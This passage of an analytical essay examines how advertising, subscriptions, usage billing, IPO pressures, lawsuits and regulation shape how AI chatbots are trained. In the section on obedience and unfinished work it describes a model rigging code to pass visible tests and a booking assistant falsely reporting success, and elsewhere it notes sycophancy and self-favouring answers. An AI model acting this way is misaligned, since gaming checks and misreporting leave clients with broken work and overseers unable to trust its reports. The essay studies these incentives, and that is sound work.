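The ads also came to use more of what people tell ChatGPT. In January OpenAI planned to match ads to the current conversation. By August its system could also draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, in some countries and depending on the person's settings. This didn't break the January principles, which already allowed for personalisation. By then OpenAI was also going to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people.

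OpenAI reported on 26 March, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. Those measures are the company's own, and they would miss the most worrying failure, in which an answer steers a user towards a sponsor without her noticing, because she would have no reason to trust it less. Users may not notice such steering, since few participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments recognised flattery as bias. A better check would be to ask one model the same shopping questions with and without ads and compare the products it recommends.

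### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years at OpenAI on safety policy and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February. She explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She did not object to advertising as such, since models are expensive to run and ads bring in money.

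She objected to combining ads with what users had confided. People had told ChatGPT about medical fears, failing relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She called the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", as quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. She pointed out that Facebook had also once promised users control over their data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* treated distrust of OpenAI's promises as central to her case.

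The comparison with Facebook is a prediction about where OpenAI is heading, so good conduct in the first year would not refute it. It describes the present less well, because Facebook depends on advertising, whereas OpenAI's revenue had already passed $20 billion a year before it sold any ads. Even $3 billion in ad revenue would be at most about 15% of the total. A promise that restrains a small line of business is easier to keep than one that restrains the main one. OpenAI's promise will be tested if ads grow so much that keeping it means missing a revenue target.

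### Anthropic's pledge

Five days before Hitzig resigned, Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think*, which promised that Claude would show no sponsored links, that advertisers would not influence its answers, and that it would include no product placements users had not asked for. Anthropic also used the pledge in its marketing, with a Super Bowl television campaign that included the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude".

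Anthropic gave the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. (OpenAI's ban on ads near health topics might cover this case.) Anthropic also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company an incentive to encourage longer and more frequent use, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. The effects of an advertising incentive are also hard to predict, it said, because developers don't yet fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into behaviour. Finally, it argued that advertising incentives have tended to expand once companies build them into revenue targets.

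The pledge has limits. Anthropic said that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that it would explain why if it ever had to revisit the policy. It also plans to let Claude buy and book things when users ask. Eight months after the pledge, Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, showed no advertising business, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

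That is good evidence that Anthropic has kept its word, but doing so has cost it little advertising revenue because Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT. The research firm Emarketer expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% to use ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's claim that Claude's "only incentive" is to give a helpful answer goes too far, since Finke and Casper found Claude models slightly gentler about Anthropic's scandals than about other companies'.

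### Who pays

*Anthropic*, a profile by the investment researcher Sacra based on the amended prospectus, puts the company's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Usage charges brought in 79% and subscriptions 21%. Companies also buy subscriptions, so this isn't quite a split between businesses and individuals. The August announcement lists four sources of income for OpenAI (consumer subscriptions, business contracts, usage charges and ads) but gives a figure only for ads.

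The amounts per customer differ greatly. The first row below divides the $3 billion by ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Some of those users see no ads, so the figure for those who do is higher.

| Customer | Approximate revenue per year |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT user, from advertising | $3 |
| ChatGPT Go subscriber | $96 |
| One of Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers | $230 |
| One of Anthropic's 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 | $2.2 million |

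One large Anthropic customer brings in about as much revenue as 730,000 people looking at ads. Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, or some $8 billion in nine months. If one of them complains that Claude refuses too much, a manager will take the call, while the same complaint from a free user is only counted in a statistic.

### How each kind of payment could reach training

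Advertisers pay for attention, but in ChatGPT they increasingly pay for action. Most campaigns now pay by the click or aim at an outcome such as a sale. A developer's yearly income from one user is then roughly

conversations × share with an ad × clicks per ad × price per click

With invented figures of 360 conversations, ads in 20% of them, clicks on 2% of the ads and $2 a click, the ads would bring in $2.88. Longer conversations raise this revenue only if they lead to more ads or clicks. What people talk about matters more. Suppose a user says she is tired of her kitchen. One candidate model suggests rearranging the cupboards, and another asks about her budget for new ones. The second creates more chances to sell, even though no advertiser influenced the answer. If staff see advertising revenue when they choose which candidate to release, ads will influence training. OpenAI appears to forbid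 this in its principles, where it says it optimises answers for helpfulness, but outsiders can't see which figures its staff consult.

A developer profits most from flat-fee subscribers who renew without using much computing power, and they may renew out of attachment as well as because the chatbot is useful. Anthropic's argument against ads therefore applies partly to its own subscriptions, since it also benefits when subscribers return.

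Businesses want finished work, but most of Anthropic's revenue depends on the amount of text its models process. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. An agent that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 to fix a fault in a program costs the client $10. If it does unnecessary work, reading three million tokens and writing 200,000, the same repair costs $16, and Anthropic earns 60% more. The unnecessary work is comparable to a chatbot prolonging a conversation after the user tries to leave.

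Business customers get a bill, which gives them a defence that lonely users lack. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeated a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and the head of another company warned that firms would switch to cheaper models. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Price competition gives the company a strong reason to train its models to complete tasks cheaply, at least where clients compare costs per task.

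### Obedience and unfinished work

In many business uses, the person talking to the model isn't the developer's customer. For example, a phone company might pay Anthropic to use Claude to answer cancellation requests. If the company instructs Claude to stall, obeying pleases the company but hurts callers who want to cancel. Developers restrict such instructions with usage policies, which cost money to enforce.

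Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This gives an idea of how much revenue strict enforcement could cost the company, which could afford the loss because its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The estimate doesn't measure harm, since a customer could break the commercial terms just by reselling access, and these customers may also have done plenty of legitimate work.

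Businesses also bring work that a program can check, which should be a more reliable basis for training than thumbs-up ratings, but a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. If training uses three tests to judge software, for example, the model can write code that returns the expected answers to those three and fails on everything else. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment did something similar when it told customers that a failed booking had gone through.

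An invented example shows when training would favour this. An honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time, and a rigged one passes them 95% of the time. If the developer adds hidden tests to some tasks, and rigged work passes those only 5% of the time while honest work still passes 60%, the average score for rigging is

0.95 × (1 − h) + 0.05 × h

where h is the share of tasks with hidden tests. Honest work scores better once h is above about 39%. Below that, training teaches the model to cheat, although every client wanted working software. The calculation assumes that the model can't tell which tasks have hidden tests. If it can, it will learn to cheat on the others.

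Business clients punish cheating that they discover, so this market rewards honesty where failures are easy to see. If software crashes soon after delivery, the developer loses the contract. But a client may not notice for years that a legal summary left out an awkward clause, and in such cases the pressure on the developer looks more like the pressure to flatter users.

### Anthropic as a listed company

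Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed the next day and raised about $93.5 billion from 1.127 billion shares. Nearly all of that money went to the company before fees. Public shareholders can press a company to put the next quarter's results first, and they can usually vote out directors who refuse.

Outside shareholders can sell their Anthropic shares, but they can't take over the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in the commentary *Anthropic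 Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The founders' voting control protects them from shareholders, but Anthropic still needs sales to pay for computing. It has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing, roughly half of it before 2031. That is more than $100 billion a year, against revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added more than $90 billion. That is enough to cover the gap for several years if sales stop growing, but for much less time if they fall.

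Expectations are already high enough that Mowshowitz described the third quarter's growth, which he put at 45% in three months, as "not good". He reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow the development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. Two weeks of trading is too little to show whether the listing has changed how Anthropic trains its models. The first useful evidence will be how the company treats a profitable model that its own staff want to delay.

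### How freely a developer chooses its market

Anthropic focused on business customers early, which has spared it much of the pressure to entertain people. By April it had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp reported by Axios. OpenAI could not easily have made the same choice by then, because most ChatGPT users were probably not paying and dropping them would have meant giving up its main advantage. Charging them all would have shut many out. Hitzig acknowledged this problem and called for arrangements that would neither exclude people nor manipulate them.

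Even so, OpenAI had several ways to cover the cost of free users. It could have limited free use more tightly, or subsidised it from business sales. It chose to run ads, sell them by the click, and let them draw on more than the current conversation. The last two decisions affect the pressure on its models at least as much as the decision to advertise, and OpenAI could reverse them more easily.

A small developer therefore has considerable choice over which pressures it faces, but it has less once it relies on one kind of customer to cover its costs. Anthropic's computing contracts now tie it to businesses that use its models more every year, much as OpenAI's audience ties it to people who pay nothing. Each company is also moving into the other's market, with OpenAI selling to companies and Anthropic selling subscriptions to individuals, so neither can count on facing only the pressures it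 chose.

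## Lawsuits and regulation of chatbots

Courts and legislatures can reduce the profit from chatbot behaviour that customers like. Suppose a more flattering chatbot would earn its developer an extra $100 million a year but harm 100 users badly enough for them or their families to sue. If each successful claim costs $6 million, as much as the Los Angeles jury awarded against Meta and YouTube, the expected cost is $600 million times the claimants' chance of winning. That cost exceeds the extra $100 million if the chance is above one in six.

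An injured person's chance of winning depends partly on which legal rule applies. Under *strict product liability*, she must prove that a product's design was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, as she must under *negligence*. If the chance of winning were 30% under strict liability and 10% under negligence, the expected costs would be $180 million and $60 million. The developer would then have a financial reason to drop the flattery only under strict liability.

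### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his distress. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In their *Complaint* (2025), they argue that OpenAI, facing competition from Google, designed GPT-4o to make people emotionally dependent. They point to its memory for personal details, human mannerisms, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations, and link these features to the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion.

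The parents also say that competition cut safety testing short. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. This left staff one week for a safety review that should have taken months, and Altman overruled those who asked for more time. The lawyers took much of this from press reports and employees' statements, so a court would still have to test it.

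OpenAI's own figures support a narrower criticism of the tests. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when staff tested it with single questions, but it scored 73.5% in the longer conversations that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-5. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

The amended complaint also accuses OpenAI of weakening its rules twice. Guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instructed the model to give distressed users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The family's lawyers say this changed their case from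 reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time.

These edits are good evidence that the rules changed but weaker evidence of why. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that promotes, encourages or depicts it, which doesn't clearly cover a teenager saying that he feels hopeless. OpenAI may also have kept the model talking out of concern for users, since a flat refusal could leave someone in a crisis alone. The 2025 rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

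OpenAI probably lost money directly on conversations like Adam's, which complicates the claim that it wanted longer ones. His parents say he sent more than 300 messages on some days. If each answer cost one cent, 300 a day would cost OpenAI $90 a month, but he paid only $20 for his subscription. Long conversations could still have helped the company by raising the usage figures it showed investors, which is closer to what the Raines allege.

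OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the chatbot and cited terms of use that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam.

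Both sides could be right about the conversations, because a model can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies, particularly if its safeguards weaken over long exchanges. A jury would have a harder time deciding whether different replies would have prevented his death.

### From one suit to dozens

Other families and users also sued. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought twelve California cases together on 3 February. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

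By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families argue that it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy before safety is a design defect. Also on 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

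If all 33 suits ended in awards of $6 million, OpenAI would owe $198 million, or about 1% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. That amount alone would not force the company to change how it trains its models. More suits, punitive damages or a ruling that any similar design is defective could increase the total considerably.

State governments have a different legal theory. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement, and they say it rushed releases without enough testing. A company can respond to a claim about false promises by making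 its chatbot safer or by promising less, but promising less does less to protect it from product liability claims.

OpenAI is also defending suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

### Character.AI

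Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company in October 2024. She sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge also treated the chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The ruling does not bind the California judge, but plaintiffs can cite it.

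Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended the best chance of a trial on whether a companion chatbot's design caused a death. They also showed other developers that such suits can cost money before they reach a jury.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's governor signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service.

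| Subject | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was |
| Breaks | Remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| Sexual content | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
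| Self-harm | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services |
| Reporting | From July 2027, report each year how many of these referrals it made |
| Damages | Pay people injured by a violation their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |

None of these clauses limits what a company may reward in training. The law would let a developer train a companion chatbot to prolong conversations, as Chai did, while showing teenagers a notice every three hours. Adam Raine's parents say he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. If he had spent those hours in one sitting, the law would have required only one reminder.

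An earlier draft of the bill came much closer to regulating the training objective. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The clause would have been hard to enforce because people also use a chatbot more when it becomes more helpful, and a court would have had to distinguish that increase from one caused by the banned tactics. The bill as passed requires operators to interrupt long conversations but does not require them to stop training chatbots to prolong them.

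### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they made money from engagement, tested for harm and protected children. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. The inquiry did not limit which engagement measures companies could use, but having to describe those measures to a regulator may lead companies to choose them more carefully.

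In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Companies selling shares routinely warn of such risks, so the statement is weak evidence that a design change is coming, though it does show that Anthropic's lawyers consider one possible.

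### What changed after legal pressure

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI also promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. When the parental controls came out, no court had ruled against the company and California's law was not yet in force. The suit had threatened OpenAI with damages and bad publicity at the same time, so it is hard to tell which led to the controls. Publicity is the likelier reason for the speed, since any damages were probably years away. Publicity alone had already made OpenAI withdraw HH, its flattering April update, within days.

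The Raines call these changes cosmetic because OpenAI did not restore the rule on refusal. That is an overstatement, since OpenAI also updated GPT-5 in October to recognise distress more reliably. But parental controls operate outside the model and do not change what its training rewards.

Character.AI made a larger change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Legal pressure is a more likely cause here than bad publicity, which the company had faced since Garcia sued a year earlier without giving up its teenage users. By late October it also faced a court ruling against it, several more suits, the federal inquiry and a new state law, and senators had just proposed banning companions for minors. None of these yet required the company to give up those users.

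The company blamed its 2026 bankruptcy partly on legal difficulties, an example of how law can affect which developers survive in the market. But the buyer took over the app and its models, so the product could outlast the company that bore the consequences of its mistakes.

### A ban on one profitable behaviour

The European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, introduced the ban and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

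Downloads of Grok's app rose in January 2026, when its image tools accepted requests that most large rivals refused. A ban removes any such advantage in Europe if regulators enforce it. The Act's highest fines, which are for prohibited practices, can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

A ban works best when a regulator can recognise the banned behaviour in a single output. For example, an inspector can ask an app to undress the person in a photograph and see whether it complies. Flattery is much harder to define, and a law against it would have to distinguish encouraging answers from sycophantic ones.

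### Developers who ask for common rules

Some developers say competition keeps them from being careful on their own. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, but opposed a general pause. Rules like these, applied to every developer, would let a company slow down without losing customers to rivals.

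Critics suspect that such rules would mostly help the companies that ask for them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The charge has some force because the cost of complying could weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Amodei's rules are for frontier developers, which would spare most small firms, but a challenger would face the cost just as it began to catch up. On the other hand, a 90-day wait would hurt the leading developers most, because they have the strongest models to hold back.

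The developers' argument is also stronger for some behaviours than others. A company that delays a more capable model may lose business customers who can measure the difference. But OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic without a rule that applied to all developers, and ChatGPT kept gaining users, though more slowly. A developer that wants to stop training for approval therefore has less reason to wait for a law.
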